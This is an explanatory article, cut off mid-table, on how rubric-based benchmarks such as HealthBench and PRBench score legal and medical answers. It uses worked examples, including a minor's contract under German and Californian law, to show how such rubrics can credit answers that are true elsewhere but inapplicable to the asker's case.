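# How rubric grading credits legal and medical answers that do not apply to the case

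## How rubrics score legal and medical answers

In AI testing, a rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer. Developers use rubrics for questions with no single correct answer, including many that people take to a lawyer or a doctor. An expert writes the criteria for each question. A grader, usually a second language model, decides which criteria the answer meets, and the points add up to a score. Researchers use these scores to compare models and, as *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) notes, now also to train them.

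A legal or medical statement can be true and still be the wrong answer for the person who asked, a problem that tests of general knowledge mostly avoid. Neighbouring states have different wiretapping laws, medical societies revise their guidelines, and a drug that helps most patients can injure a few. The score for a true but inapplicable answer depends on what the criteria test and how the points add up.

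### Questions without an answer key

Early tests of medical language models used multiple-choice questions, such as those in MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing examination. A program can mark these by comparing the chosen letter with the key. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) object that such tests do not represent real use, in which people ask open questions that often have no verifiable correct answer. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) turned to rubrics for a similar reason in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*. Their company reported that its clinical assistant had answered 95.4% of licensing-examination questions correctly, and they suspected that such a score could hide failures in practice.

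The other ways to mark open-ended answers each have drawbacks. Clinicians can read every answer, which Farrow and colleagues call the gold standard, but this is slow and hard to scale. Users can vote for the better of two answers, but *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a large rubric benchmark for law and finance, describes the resulting scores as noisy, subjective and lacking expert grounding. A language model can give each answer an overall mark, but with biases unrelated to clinical correctness. A rubric breaks the overall mark into many small judgements that an expert sets in advance.

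One of PRBench's published samples shows why a key would not do. A police officer searched a man's house in New Hampshire without a warrant. The man recorded the officer on his phone, the officer arrested him in his driveway, and he now faces an indictment for felony wiretapping because the video has sound. His lawyer asks for the best strategy before trial. A good reply combines a constitutional argument, a reading of the state statute and some procedural advice, and two competent lawyers would write it differently. The rubric for this question has more than twenty criteria, of which these are seven:

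| What the answer does | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cites *Glik v. Cunniffe* (2011) as the prevailing federal law in the region | Legal accuracy | +10 |
| Argues for dismissal if the indictment does not plead a knowing mental state | Procedural correctness | +9 |
| Recognises, from *State v. Mueller*, that the charge requires a knowing intent to break the statute | Legal accuracy | +8 |
| Infers that anyone could see or overhear what happens in a driveway | Application of law to the facts | +7 |
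| Notes that the New Hampshire statute differs from the Massachusetts one | Legal accuracy | +5 |
| Suggests approaching the prosecutor before filing a motion | Practical utility | +3 |
| Mentions *State v. Gerring* | Legal accuracy | negative (−4 to −7) |

### From criteria to a score

The expert who writes a rubric gives every criterion a whole-number weight. In PRBench, the weights run from −10 to +10, excluding zero. The expert first chooses one of six levels, from "critically important" (+8 to +10) down to "critically detrimental" (−8 to −10), then picks a number. Positive criteria describe something a good answer contains, while negative criteria describe a fault, so an answer that "meets" a negative criterion has that fault and loses points.

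The grader then judges each criterion separately. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation of an open-source version of a medical benchmark, says that the grader receives the whole conversation and a single criterion, then returns a verdict of met or not met, with no partial credit. A conversation may need ten to twenty calls to the grader.

Write *w* for the weight of a criterion and let *I* be 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. The score of one answer is then

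$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i I_i}{\sum_{i:\, w_i > 0} w_i}$$

An answer's score is the points it earns, minus any penalties, divided by the most points an answer could earn. An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1. Content that no criterion covers does not affect the score, whether it is helpful or harmful.

A medical case that Ravichandran and colleagues print can serve for the arithmetic. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia has a joint bleed that will not stop, and that the patient's blood pressure is falling in spite of treatment with clotting factor. Four criteria appear:

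- call for help within the first sentence or two (+10)
- fail to direct the clinician to emergency help (−10)
- mention fluid resuscitation (+7)
- give specific dosing for the clotting factor (+8)

The company's assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose and didn't tell the clinician to call for help. It earned 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, a score of −0.12. Because it left out the call for help, it missed ten points and had another ten deducted.

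A benchmark's headline figure is the mean score over all questions, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. No single answer can score above 1, so clipping changes the mean only when it is negative. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) restates the procedure and points out that every conversation counts equally in the mean, however many criteria it has. Ravichandran and colleagues give pseudocode that instead clips each answer's score before averaging, which can raise the mean but never lower it. Averaging the haemophilia answer with a perfect one would give 0.50 by their method and 0.44 by the official one.

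For comparisons within a single category of criteria, Akyürek and colleagues use a variant that subtracts the lowest possible total from both the numerator and the denominator, because some categories in a given rubric contain only negative criteria and would otherwise have a denominator of zero. By that formula, the haemophilia answer would score (−3 + 10) / (25 + 10), or 0.20, rather than below zero.

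### HealthBench and PRBench

Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Some of the conversations are synthetic, and others come from people trying to make models fail. They include conversations from both laypeople and clinicians. The criteria are question-specific, so physicians wrote each one for a single conversation, whereas a generic criterion such as "the answer is accurate" could apply to any.

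Each criterion belongs to one of five axes. According to Inspect Evals, 39% of criteria assess completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% context awareness, 8% communication quality and 4% instruction following. Context awareness covers whether the answer responds to cues such as the user's role or the limits of local health care, and whether it asks for missing information. The conversations fall into seven themes. The largest, global health, has 1,097 conversations on adapting advice to different health systems and resources.

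The data company Scale AI released PRBench in November 2025. It has 1,100 tasks, 500 in law and 600 in finance. Each task has 10 to 30 criteria, for a total of 19,356. The 182 professionals who wrote the tasks drew on questions from their own work or from their clients, and all the legal writers hold law degrees. A little under half of the legal questions are written from a non-expert user's point of view.

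The criteria had to follow five rules. Each criterion had to be correct and precise, atomic (testing exactly one thing), objective enough that most readers would agree on whether an answer meets it, and self-contained, with everything the grader needs in its text. Together, the criteria had to cover all aspects of a perfect answer without repeating one another, so that a model would not lose points twice for the same mistake. The published samples do not always follow these rules. At least three criteria in the New Hampshire rubric reward some version of the point that the officer had no reasonable expectation of privacy, and one criterion in the finance sample gives its ten points only if the answer names all four steps in a list.

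Akyürek and colleagues checked both the criteria and the grader. Experts who had not written the tasks reviewed whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant, and they agreed 93.9% of the time. To test the grader, the researchers had two experts and several models mark answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 tasks. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two markers agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. OpenAI's o4-mini reached 0.603 against the experts, and the two experts reached 0.589 against each other. Scale AI chose o4-mini because it was cheap and did about as well as the alternatives. OpenAI made a similar check for HealthBench and found that its grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agree with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors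 in medical benchmark*.

These are respectable results, though a kappa of 0.6 leaves a good deal of disagreement, both among experts and between experts and the machine. The 93.9% covers only criteria on the list, and kappa measures only whether the grader applies those criteria as an expert would, so a missing criterion lowers neither figure. The safeguard against such gaps was the second expert who had earlier reviewed and edited each task.

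The choice of grader can also change the scores, so scores from different graders can't safely be compared. Inspect Evals ran the full HealthBench with GPT-4o mini as the grader instead of GPT-4.1. The old model GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.22, compared with 0.16 in the original paper, while GPT-4o scored 0.32 in both.

The launch scores for both benchmarks are now out of date. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60 on HealthBench in 2025, while physicians working without AI scored 0.13. The physicians' score is a poor measure of medical skill, because a terse reply that is right for the patient meets few of the criteria that reward completeness. By November 2026 the original HealthBench no longer distinguished between current models. Nie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *InclusionMed*, ran eight models on it and dropped it from their index because the standard deviation of the scores was no more than 4 points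 out of 100. They kept its successor, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases built on clinicians' own queries and adjusts scores for answer length. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its current flagship model, OpenAI reports that this model scored 63.4% on HealthBench Professional and that the best Claude model, Fable 5, scored 60.9%. OpenAI made the benchmark and ran the Claude models itself, so the small gap deserves some caution.

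On PRBench, the best model at launch scored 0.50 on all the legal tasks and 0.37 on the harder half. In late October 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 led the public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, with 61.6 out of 100. The leaderboard appears to cover all 500 legal tasks, since its 49.9 for GPT-5 Pro matches the best score at launch. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47.6, no better than GPT-5 Pro, which is a year older. The leading systems in both fields still miss more than a third of the available points.

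### The case context

Whether a legal or medical answer is correct depends on the governing jurisdiction, the relevant date, and the facts of the client or patient. Together, these make up the case context. An answer is applicable if it is correct for the case context of the question.

In the New Hampshire question, jurisdiction matters because even a faultless account of the Massachusetts wiretapping statute would mislead the lawyer. The two states' statutes differ in scope and in the mental state they require. The date matters when a physician recommends a treatment threshold that was correct until the guideline's publisher revised it. To show that individual facts matter, Farrow and colleagues give the example of an answer that recommends isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient.

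A question may state its context, imply it or leave it out, and benchmark builders have given its three parts unequal care. Akyürek and colleagues encouraged their experts to hint at the jurisdiction where it mattered, partly to test jurisdiction-specific reasoning and partly to make the criteria less subjective. An automatic classification later found 114 countries and dependencies among the tasks, and 47 US states and territories. Medical benchmarks are vaguer about place. Across the five in their index, Nie and colleagues could determine a country for only 338 of 1,034 tasks, and 318 of those were set in the United States. Many clinical questions have the same answer everywhere, but a missing country is a defect when the answer depends on which drugs or services are available.

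Dates have received less attention, and none of PRBench's five rules covers them. Nie and colleagues audit a benchmark for timeliness, checking whether its tasks and reference standards still apply as guidelines and policies change. But their audit covers the benchmark as a whole and does not specify for the grader which year applies to a given question.

The question is most likely to include facts about the individual already, though seldom all of them. HealthBench has 594 conversations that test whether a model recognises that something is missing and asks for it. Current models are weakest at this. On HealthBench Professional, the ten best models in Nie and colleagues' index had a median pass rate of 66.1% on criteria about gathering and clarifying information, the lowest of the eight kinds of criteria. They did best, at 79.7%, on criteria about adapting to context and resources, but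 only 27 of the whole index's 2,331 rubric items had that label, compared with 1,211 for medical accuracy. Each item could have only one label, and some of the accuracy items may well also depend on the patient or the place.

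## The difference between a true statement and an applicable one

The rule that a minor may cancel a contract holds for most purchases in California, but not for all of them, and not in every other place. Let *k* stand for a case context (jurisdiction, date and facts), *k*₀ for the asker's own, and *H*(*r*, *k*) for "rule *r* holds in context *k*". Then

$$r \text{ is true somewhere} \iff H(r,k) \text{ for at least one } k, \qquad r \text{ is applicable} \iff H(r,k_0)$$

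An answer is correct only if the rule it relies on holds in the asker's case, *k*₀. Many rules that are true in other cases do not apply to the person asking.

A statement that specifies its context stays true elsewhere, even where it doesn't apply. "In California, a minor may cancel a contract" is still true in Munich, but it is the wrong answer for a family there that wants to cancel a contract under German law. Whether an answer applies depends on the question, so a grader who checks only whether the statement is true will miss the error.

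*LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal reasoning tests, treats recalling the relevant rule and applying it to the facts as separate skills, and notes that the relevant rule may differ between California and New York. That rule depends mostly on jurisdiction and date, and an answer can go wrong by using a different rule or by misjudging whether the facts meet the rule's conditions.

*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) contrasts law with medicine, whose claims it describes as resting on a stable biological reality. That is fair for statements about how the body works, but less so for recommendations, which are what patients usually want. The biology of isotretinoin is the same in every patient, but the advice to take it is wrong for a pregnant one. The same definition applies to medical answers, except that *r* is the recommendation and the jurisdiction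 covers local guidelines, licences and services.

### One purchase under three laws

A 16-year-old buys a paid online membership, and the family asks whether they can get out of the contract. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossLex*, a benchmark that sets the same facts under Chinese, Californian and German law, describe three outcomes for such a purchase:

| Governing law | Who decides | What that person can do |
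|---|---|---|
| China | The minor's guardian | Ratify the contract, on which its validity may depend |
| California | The minor | Cancel ("disaffirm") the contract |
| Germany | The minor's legal representative | Consent beforehand or approve afterwards |

The statutes support the German and Californian rows, with exceptions. The Chinese row rests on Yang and colleagues' account alone.

Sections 106 and 107 of the German Civil Code give minors aged seven and over limited capacity to contract (University of Texas School of Law, *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, English translation). These minors need their representative's consent unless the transaction brings them only a legal advantage. A paid membership needs consent because it creates a duty to pay. Under section 108, a contract made without that consent takes effect only if the representative ratifies it (also reproduced in English by Edward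 Elgar).

CrossLex's short description leaves out section 110, the "pocket money" rule. European Consumer Centre Germany's *Contracts with minors* includes a template letter that parents can use to dispute internet subscriptions. The letter argues that section 110 does not apply because the price is far above the child's pocket money. If the 16-year-old had paid for a cheap membership out of pocket money, that argument would fail, and the contract might well be binding without further approval.

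In California, section 6700 of the Family Code lets a minor contract as an adult can, subject to a power to disaffirm. Section 6710, in FindLaw's *California Code, Family Code*, lets the minor disaffirm before reaching majority or within a reasonable time afterwards, and Counsel Stack's *California § 6710* has the same wording for 2026. Section 6712, in Public.Law's *Family Code section 6712*, protects some contracts for necessities from being disaffirmed, but these are unlikely to include a membership. Section 6701, in Justia's *2010 California Code* (2010), bars minors from contracts about personal property outside their immediate possession or control. If a court put an online membership in that class, the minor would have no valid contract to cancel.

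The family's next step depends on which law governs. In Germany, the parents can refuse to ratify the contract. In California, the power to disaffirm it belongs to the 16-year-old, and the parents' refusal does not void it. "Minors can usually get out of such contracts" would sound right to families in all three places, but it doesn't specify who has to act.

The Chinese and German rows look alike because both rules depend on an adult's approval, but that is weak evidence that the rules match. *When Legal AI Sounds Right But Fails Across Borders* (2026), an article in the legal-technology publication Artificial Lawyer, warns that doctrines with the same name can have different effects. Yang and colleagues matched legal issues across countries by function rather than wording for much the same reason.

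The date matters in this example as well. An old California Supreme Court opinion in the SCOCAL archive applies an earlier code, under which some buyers over 18 were still minors. Unlike buyers under 18, they had to give back what they had received if they disaffirmed. Californians now come of age at 18, so a 19-year-old with the same membership would get a different answer today. Even an official text can be out of date. The English version of the German Civil Code on Gesetze im Internet, the German government's legislation site, includes amendments up to August 2021 and carries a warning that the German text may be newer.

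### Errors that resemble it

Suppose that the family lives in Munich and German law governs the contract. An answer could mislead them in at least four ways:

| Error | What the family reads | Correct if California law governed? |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated authority | An invented judgment lets minors cancel memberships | No |
| Real source that does not support the claim | Section 107 of the German Civil Code gives 14 days to cancel | No |
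| Topic mentioned but wrongly explained | German law requires parental consent only below the age of seven | No |
| Inapplicable rule | The minor may disaffirm under section 6710 of the California Family Code | Yes |

The last column suggests a test. An error is one of applicability if changing the asker's jurisdiction, date or facts could make the same answer correct. An answer that cites an invented judgment, or claims that section 107 contains a cancellation period, is false wherever the asker lives. Molfetta and colleagues use "misgrounding" for a related fault, in which an answer cites a real case for a holding that the court never made.

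Looking up the citation exposes only the invented judgment. Some automatic checks are even less strict. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in legal AI agents, includes a data-filtering prompt that tells the model to judge whether elements are present, not whether they are correct. An answer gets full marks for citation if it contains at least one specific law. This may be harmless for filtering out incomplete answers, but an answer with any of the four errors could pass.

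Checking whether a source exists may also be becoming less useful. According to *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), earlier legal AI systems invented citations, while systems that retrieve documents before answering tend to cite real ones anachronistically or incompletely.

### What is lost by scoring only the conclusion

Kuzma, in *Jurisdiction-Sensitive Legal AI*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that matching conclusions is the wrong target for legal AI. The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

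1. Evaluators commonly count a legal AI system as correct when its conclusion matches a reference answer.
2. Whether a conclusion is legally acceptable, open to review, applicable or procedurally available depends on its context, sources, order of authority, burdens of proof, procedure, date and language, and on "defeaters", which override an otherwise good argument.
3. A full legal answer is therefore a structured record with fields for these things, and it is valid in a jurisdiction only if the fields pass that jurisdiction's tests.
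4. Scoring the conclusion alone discards all the other fields.
5. Many different records share the same conclusion, and some of them fail the tests.
6. A correct conclusion therefore does not guarantee a valid argument behind it. Nor does it reveal whether that argument is accepted, defeated, unresolved, outdated or procedurally unavailable.

Kuzma treats answer-only scoring as a projection π that reduces a record *c* to its bare conclusion, π(*c*). If a valid record *c* and an invalid record *c*′ have the same conclusion, so that π(*c*) = π(*c*′), any score that depends only on the conclusion must be the same for both.

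If the Munich parents refuse to approve the contract and the pocket-money rule does not apply, it is correct to conclude that the seller cannot enforce it. One answer reaches this conclusion through section 108 of the German Civil Code, and another through a minor's power to disaffirm a contract under Californian law. An evaluator who reads only the conclusion grades both answers the same, even though the second implies that the child must cancel the contract, when under German law the parents must refuse approval.

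The inference is hard to fault if valid and invalid arguments can share a conclusion. How much it matters depends on how often they do, and Kuzma applies the framework only qualitatively, to documented failures and governance actions. Human examiners already grade reasoning as well as conclusions. On the Thai Bar Council's 2014 marking scale, reproduced in the Thai legal benchmark *NitiBench+* (2026), a right answer with unusable reasoning earns at most 1 point out of 10, while a wrong answer with good reasoning earns 2 to 4. *GANDR* (2026), a paper on auditing claims in legal answers, includes a grading prompt that instructs the model to treat two answers as different if they disagree on the controlling rule.

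The argument does not directly target rubrics, because they can credit sources and reasoning as well as conclusions. Kuzma's own remedy is a rubric with fourteen criteria for the fields of the record. But two answers that meet the same criteria receive the same score, so if no criterion depends on the jurisdiction, the rubric score does not reflect it either.

### Hallucination as a failure of warrant

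In *Position*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) apply a similar idea to each claim in an answer. They argue that evaluators should treat legal hallucination as a failure of "warrant", meaning that the law does not license the claim, and not merely as factual inaccuracy or bad citation.

The main example is a person who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure sets a 30-day limit, so an answer that cites it has a real source on the right topic. That limit would apply if the defendant were a private company, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

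In their framework, an authority warrants a claim in a given legal context if it meets five conditions:

- the source exists
- it supports the claim
- it applies in that context, including the jurisdiction and the stage of the case
- it is current on the date of analysis
- it has the legal status that the answer attributes to it, so that a dissent, for example, does not pass for binding law

Existing measures check only some of these conditions, so an answer can score well on them and still mislead. Warrant is also a stricter standard than applicability. An answer that gives the correct 60-day limit but cites an invented case states the applicable rule without a warrant for it.

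Taranukhin and Shwartz limit the test to consequential claims, those whose truth would plausibly affect what the user does or how the user judges a legal risk. They judge separately whether the system should have answered, narrowed its answer, asked for facts, warned the user, corrected a false premise or abstained. To provoke failures, they propose seven families of stress tests:

| Family | Situation | What a good answer does |
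|---|---|---|
| False premise | The user assumes a rule, remedy or source that does not exist | Corrects the premise and asks for missing facts |
| Near-miss authority | A source is on topic but does not support the claim | Does not treat a shared topic as support |
| Temporal shift | The law changes, for instance through an amendment or a later ruling | Applies the rule in force on the date of analysis |
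| Hierarchy conflict | A lower authority contradicts a controlling one | Ranks the sources by legal status |
| Public-user underspecification | The user leaves out the place, dates, parties or stage of the case | Gives limited procedural information and asks for the rest |
| Source omission | The retrieved documents lack a controlling exception | Avoids broad claims and mentions the limits of the search |
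| Cross-jurisdiction transfer | A rule is true in one legal system but not in another | Relies on local authority or narrows the claim |

They also labelled a small sample of 18 answers, writing three by hand for each of six prompts: a default rule with a real source, a broad refusal, and a narrower answer that states its conditions. The sample contained 42 pairs of a claim and its authority. By design, every answer passed the checks for real and relevant sources, but five of the six default answers failed on warrant. The exception was the answer about an appeal against a private company, where the 30-day default is correct. All six refusals failed on response policy because they withheld help that the system could safely have given.

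No AI model wrote these answers, and Taranukhin and Shwartz designed the prompts to produce failures, so the proportions are not error rates. The sample shows that a person can apply the labels and that an answer can pass a citation check but fail on warrant. Taranukhin and Shwartz acknowledge the limitation and propose a trial with 20 to 50 prompts, real systems and two annotators. They add that their case would weaken if the new labels rarely changed an evaluation's outcome.

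### Hard cases

The definition of applicability assumes a known context, but many questions do not supply one. In one of the six prompts, a tenant whose landlord will not repair the heating asks how many days there are to file a claim. The answer "Generally 30 days" is unsupported because the deadline depends on the place and the forum. Taranukhin and Shwartz prefer an answer that offers to explain the usual steps for requesting repairs, then asks for the location and the date of notice. When a question fits several contexts, an answer can state a rule without conditions only if the rule holds in all of them. Otherwise, it should state what the rule depends on or ask for the missing context. A currency or the name of a court can narrow the possibilities, but the language of the question is a poor guide because a family in Munich may well write in English.

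Knowing where the family lives does not always settle which law governs. The seller of the membership may be a Californian company whose terms choose Californian law. Courts then use conflict-of-laws rules to decide which law governs each issue, and these rules may assign the minor's capacity and the rest of the contract to different laws. An answer that assumes German law from the family's address may be right, but it omits the step of checking which law applies.

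Even within one country, the controlling authority may be uncertain. Another prompt is about whether a court must dismiss a case when the deadline for a bankruptcy appeal has been missed. According to Taranukhin and Shwartz, that depends on the governing statute and the case law of the regional appeals court. When valid sources conflict, the applicable answer accurately describes what remains unsettled. Taranukhin and Shwartz would credit an answer for identifying the conflict and penalise one that presents a contested view as settled.

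Some people want only general principles. If a student asks how legal systems protect minors, a comparison of several systems is a proper answer, though it would still be a mistake to present California's rule as the general one. But people with a personal problem often phrase it in general terms too. "Can minors cancel subscriptions?" might come from a student or from a parent with a bill, so it is sensible to outline the law and ask for details.

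Even when nearly every legal system shares a rule, the exceptions can decide the case. According to teaching material from Maastricht University, the age of legal capacity is 18 in all European jurisdictions, and contracts do not in principle bind minors, though each jurisdiction allows exceptions. If a minor in Germany buys a cheap membership, the pocket-money exception may matter more than the shared principle. The age of 18 is not universal either, since Scotland's Age of Legal Capacity Act of 1991 lets people make contracts from the age of 16.

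Models seem to have particular trouble with legal rules that only a few states follow. *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember* tests models on simple facts under three kinds of legal rule: those of most US states, those of only a few, and hypothetical rules that no state has adopted. Models were most accurate on the majority rules, less accurate on the hypothetical ones, and least accurate on the minority rules. One explanation in the paper is that a common rule in the training data interferes with a rarer rule that contradicts it. People in a state with a minority rule would then be at greater risk of receiving an answer that is correct almost everywhere else but wrong in their state.

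### When a general answer is the right one

One could object that this asks too much of an answer, since people often want general guidance and a reply that lists every exception is hard to use. In the private-company appeal, for example, the 30-day answer was correct, and a paragraph about federal agencies would have made it longer without helping.

The objection succeeds when the general answer holds in every context the question leaves open, or when the contexts differ in ways that would not change what the person should do. The clinician in the haemophilia case should call for help in any country, even though the number to call and the available treatments vary. "Appeal deadlines can be short, so find out yours today" is sound advice for litigants in many places.

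A short answer fails when differences in law between jurisdictions affect what the person should do. "The minor can cancel" is a good short answer in California, but it could lead a German family to overlook that the parents can approve or refuse the contract. Adding a clause about who has the power to cancel would remove that risk.

An answer that is correct in every context can also be inadequate. "The rules vary, so consult a lawyer" applies almost anywhere, and it fails the tenant with no heating for the same reason the six refusals failed.

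## How a criterion gives full credit to an answer that ignores the context

Suppose that the 16-year-old with the online membership lives in Berlin. German law governs the contract, the price is well above pocket money, and the parents object to the purchase. They ask an AI model how to get out of it, and a developer scores the answer with this invented rubric:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States that contracts with minors may not be binding | +8 |
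| Advises writing to the provider | +5 |
| Advises asking for a refund | +4 |
| Suggests contacting a consumer body | +3 |

The model bases its answer on Californian law without naming it. According to the answer, a contract with a minor may not be binding, because it is valid only until the minor cancels it. Its advice is therefore that the 16-year-old write to the provider to cancel the membership and ask for a refund, and turn to a consumer organisation for help if the provider refuses. This answer meets all four criteria and scores 20/20.

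The advice is wrong for this family. Under German law, the parents can end the matter themselves by refusing to ratify the contract. If the 16-year-old wants to keep the membership, parents who trust the answer may think they can do nothing.

### What the grader decides

The grader receives the whole conversation, so it could detect that the family lives in Berlin. But the usual prompts limit it to checking whether the answer meets the criterion. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, reproduces the original benchmark's template, which includes the instruction to return "whether the criteria is met, and not whether the response is good or not".

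The instruction makes sense for negative criteria such as "Is overly verbose", one of the template's examples. A grader that marked this criterion as met because the answer was good would wrongly deduct points. But the instruction also leaves the grader nowhere to record an error that no criterion covers.

The prompts in *CoCA* (2026) and *RuACT* (2026), two papers on training models with rubric scores, are similar. Both illustrate the task with the answer "Apples are red", which satisfies the criterion "Mentions apples". The grader in *RuACT* receives the question and the criteria but no reference answer. If a criterion omits the governing rule, the grader has to supply it from its own knowledge.

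Some prompts are stricter. Under the medical template in *APTER* (2026), another training paper, a criterion is unmet if any required part is missing or incorrect. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 649 Chinese legal questions, instructs the grader to reject statements that are too general or that fit the criterion only after several steps of inference. Neither rule would change the Berlin score. The first criterion requires only a statement that contracts with minors may not be binding, which is true in Germany and stated explicitly in the answer.

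Under all four of the training and legal prompts, an answer also need not include everything that follows "such as" or "for example" in a criterion. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a criterion about reminding an employee that leaving a job requires prior notice, "for example" 30 days in writing. An answer that mentions prior notice but gives no number of days can still meet it. The number of days is the part most likely to differ between countries, but an expert who writes the local rule after "for example" makes it optional.

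### Five routes to full credit

An answer written for the wrong context can keep its points in at least five ways. The table shows how each could arise in the Berlin rubric.

| Route | What the rubric contains | Effect on the Californian answer |
|---|---|---|
| No context attached | "States that contracts with minors may not be binding" (+8) | Earns 8 points, because the statement is true in both places |
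| Topic only | "Discusses whether a minor can make a contract" (+8) | Earns 8 points, whatever rule it gives |
| Generic criterion | "The answer is legally accurate" (+8) | Earns 8 points unless the grader knows and applies the German rule |
| Wrong context | "States that the minor can cancel the contract" (+8) | Earns 8 points that the correct German answer misses |
| No negative criterion | No penalty for the Californian rule | Loses nothing for stating it |

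A criterion has no context attached when it leaves out whatever differs between the possible contexts. It can include those differences without naming a country. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an owner has mortgaged a car, pledged it to someone else and then failed to pay the repairer who holds it. The model's answer cites no statute, so it fails the criteria that require particular articles of the Chinese Civil Code, but it earns 26 points for ranking the repairer first, the mortgage second and the pledge third. The ranking criteria don't mention China, but they require the ranking that Chinese law produces, so an answer with a different ranking would fail them.

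Under a topic criterion, even a plainly wrong statement can earn the points. Farrow and colleagues sorted medical criteria into those that check a fact and those that don't. They classed "The answer should discuss the role of insulin in glucose metabolism" as not checking a fact, since many different statements could satisfy it. The fact-checking group included a criterion that type 1 diabetes results from the autoimmune destruction of insulin-producing cells, because a grader could use a reference book to determine whether an answer meets it. A grader told to reject incorrect content, as in *APTER*, might catch an answer that misstates a topic. But the Californian rule is incorrect only when applied to Berlin, and the grader would have to make that connection without being told to.

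Generic criteria depend on the grader's knowledge. Farrow and colleagues wrote a generic medical rubric for comparison, and one of its twelve criteria requires recommendations to follow "the appropriate medical guidelines". To apply it properly, a grader must work out which country's guideline is appropriate, recall the current edition and check the answer against it.

There is direct evidence that graders and clinicians differ when the standard is this loose. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) used three language models to judge whether answers to patients left out anything important. Complete answers outscored incomplete ones at rates from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. The upper end comes from HealthBench conversations, for which GPT-4.1 had helped to produce the "clinician" labels. On MedExpert, a second dataset that clinicians had annotated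 directly, no combination of model and rubric exceeded 0.56. Even when a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen, while the model's was a missing warning about pre-eclampsia. The study tested completeness, not applicability, but a grader that applies its own idea of completeness may well do the same with accuracy.

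A rubric can take on the wrong context from the material its author worked from. The experts who wrote the criteria for Chen and colleagues first wrote a reference answer, and some automatic methods also derive criteria from one. If the reference answer follows Californian law, so will the rubric. For a question from Berlin, the Californian answer would then score 20/20 and the correct German answer 12/20. A grader that knew German law should still give those scores, because its task is to judge whether an answer meets each criterion as written.

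The missing penalty matters because positive criteria reward only what is present, so an answer can satisfy all of them and still add a rule that does not apply. Benchmark authors do write penalties for this. Akyürek and colleagues give the example of deducting points for discussing section 355 of the US Internal Revenue Code when it is irrelevant to the question. This penalty is imprecise, since an answer that mentions the section only to rule it out may lose the same points. Chen and colleagues use a more precise penalty in a dispute over money that one friend sent another. It deducts eight points if the answer assumes that the two had agreed on a loan and never questions that assumption. Both kinds of penalty require the author to predict the mistake. Applying the Californian rule is a likely mistake for a model trained largely on English text, but few authors would think to list the rule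 of every other country.

### Repairing the Berlin rubric

Two changes would bring the German rule into the rubric. The first criterion becomes "States that the contract takes effect only if the parents approve it", still worth +8. A new negative criterion, "States that the contract is valid until the minor cancels it", is worth −8. The Californian answer now earns 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 points for its practical advice and loses 8, while the maximum remains 20:

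$$s = \frac{12 - 8}{20} = 0.2$$

Each change does a different job, as a comparison of four possible answers shows. All four include the same practical advice.

| Rule given in the answer | Original rubric | New first criterion only | New penalty only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German rule | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Only that minors' contracts may not be binding | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
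| Californian rule | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Both rules, as if both applied | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The original rubric gives all four answers the same score. The new first criterion alone still gives full marks to an answer that contradicts itself by giving both rules, and the penalty alone gives full marks to an answer that never explains who can end the contract. The correct answer scores higher than the other three only when the rubric includes both changes.

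Even a score of 0.2 is too high. The Californian answer gets five of its remaining points for advising someone to write to the provider, but it tells the 16-year-old to write and cancel, when the parents should write and refuse approval. If that criterion also specified who should write and why, the answer would earn 7 points and lose 8, for a score of −0.05. Criteria about practical steps can depend on the governing law as much as criteria about the law itself.

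### Which criteria separate true answers from false ones

The Berlin rubric is invented, so it cannot show how often real rubrics fail this way. The closest large test is the medical study by Farrow and colleagues, which compared the rubric scores of better and worse answers to the same questions. Their measure, the paired AUROC, is the share of pairs in which the better answer scores higher, with ties counted as half. Random scoring would average 0.5.

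The first test used 490 pairs from MedHallu, a dataset that matches correct answers to medical research questions with plausible false ones. It excluded pairs in which the correct answer made sense only alongside its source study. Three models graded every answer with three kinds of rubric. The generic rubric had twelve criteria. The other two kinds were written automatically for each question. OpenRubrics produced about eight general criteria per question, while RubricHub produced about 29 and filled them with specific facts. The first figure in each cell below is for all pairs, and the second is for the 195 hardest.

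| Rubric | Qwen3-14B | Llama3-70B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
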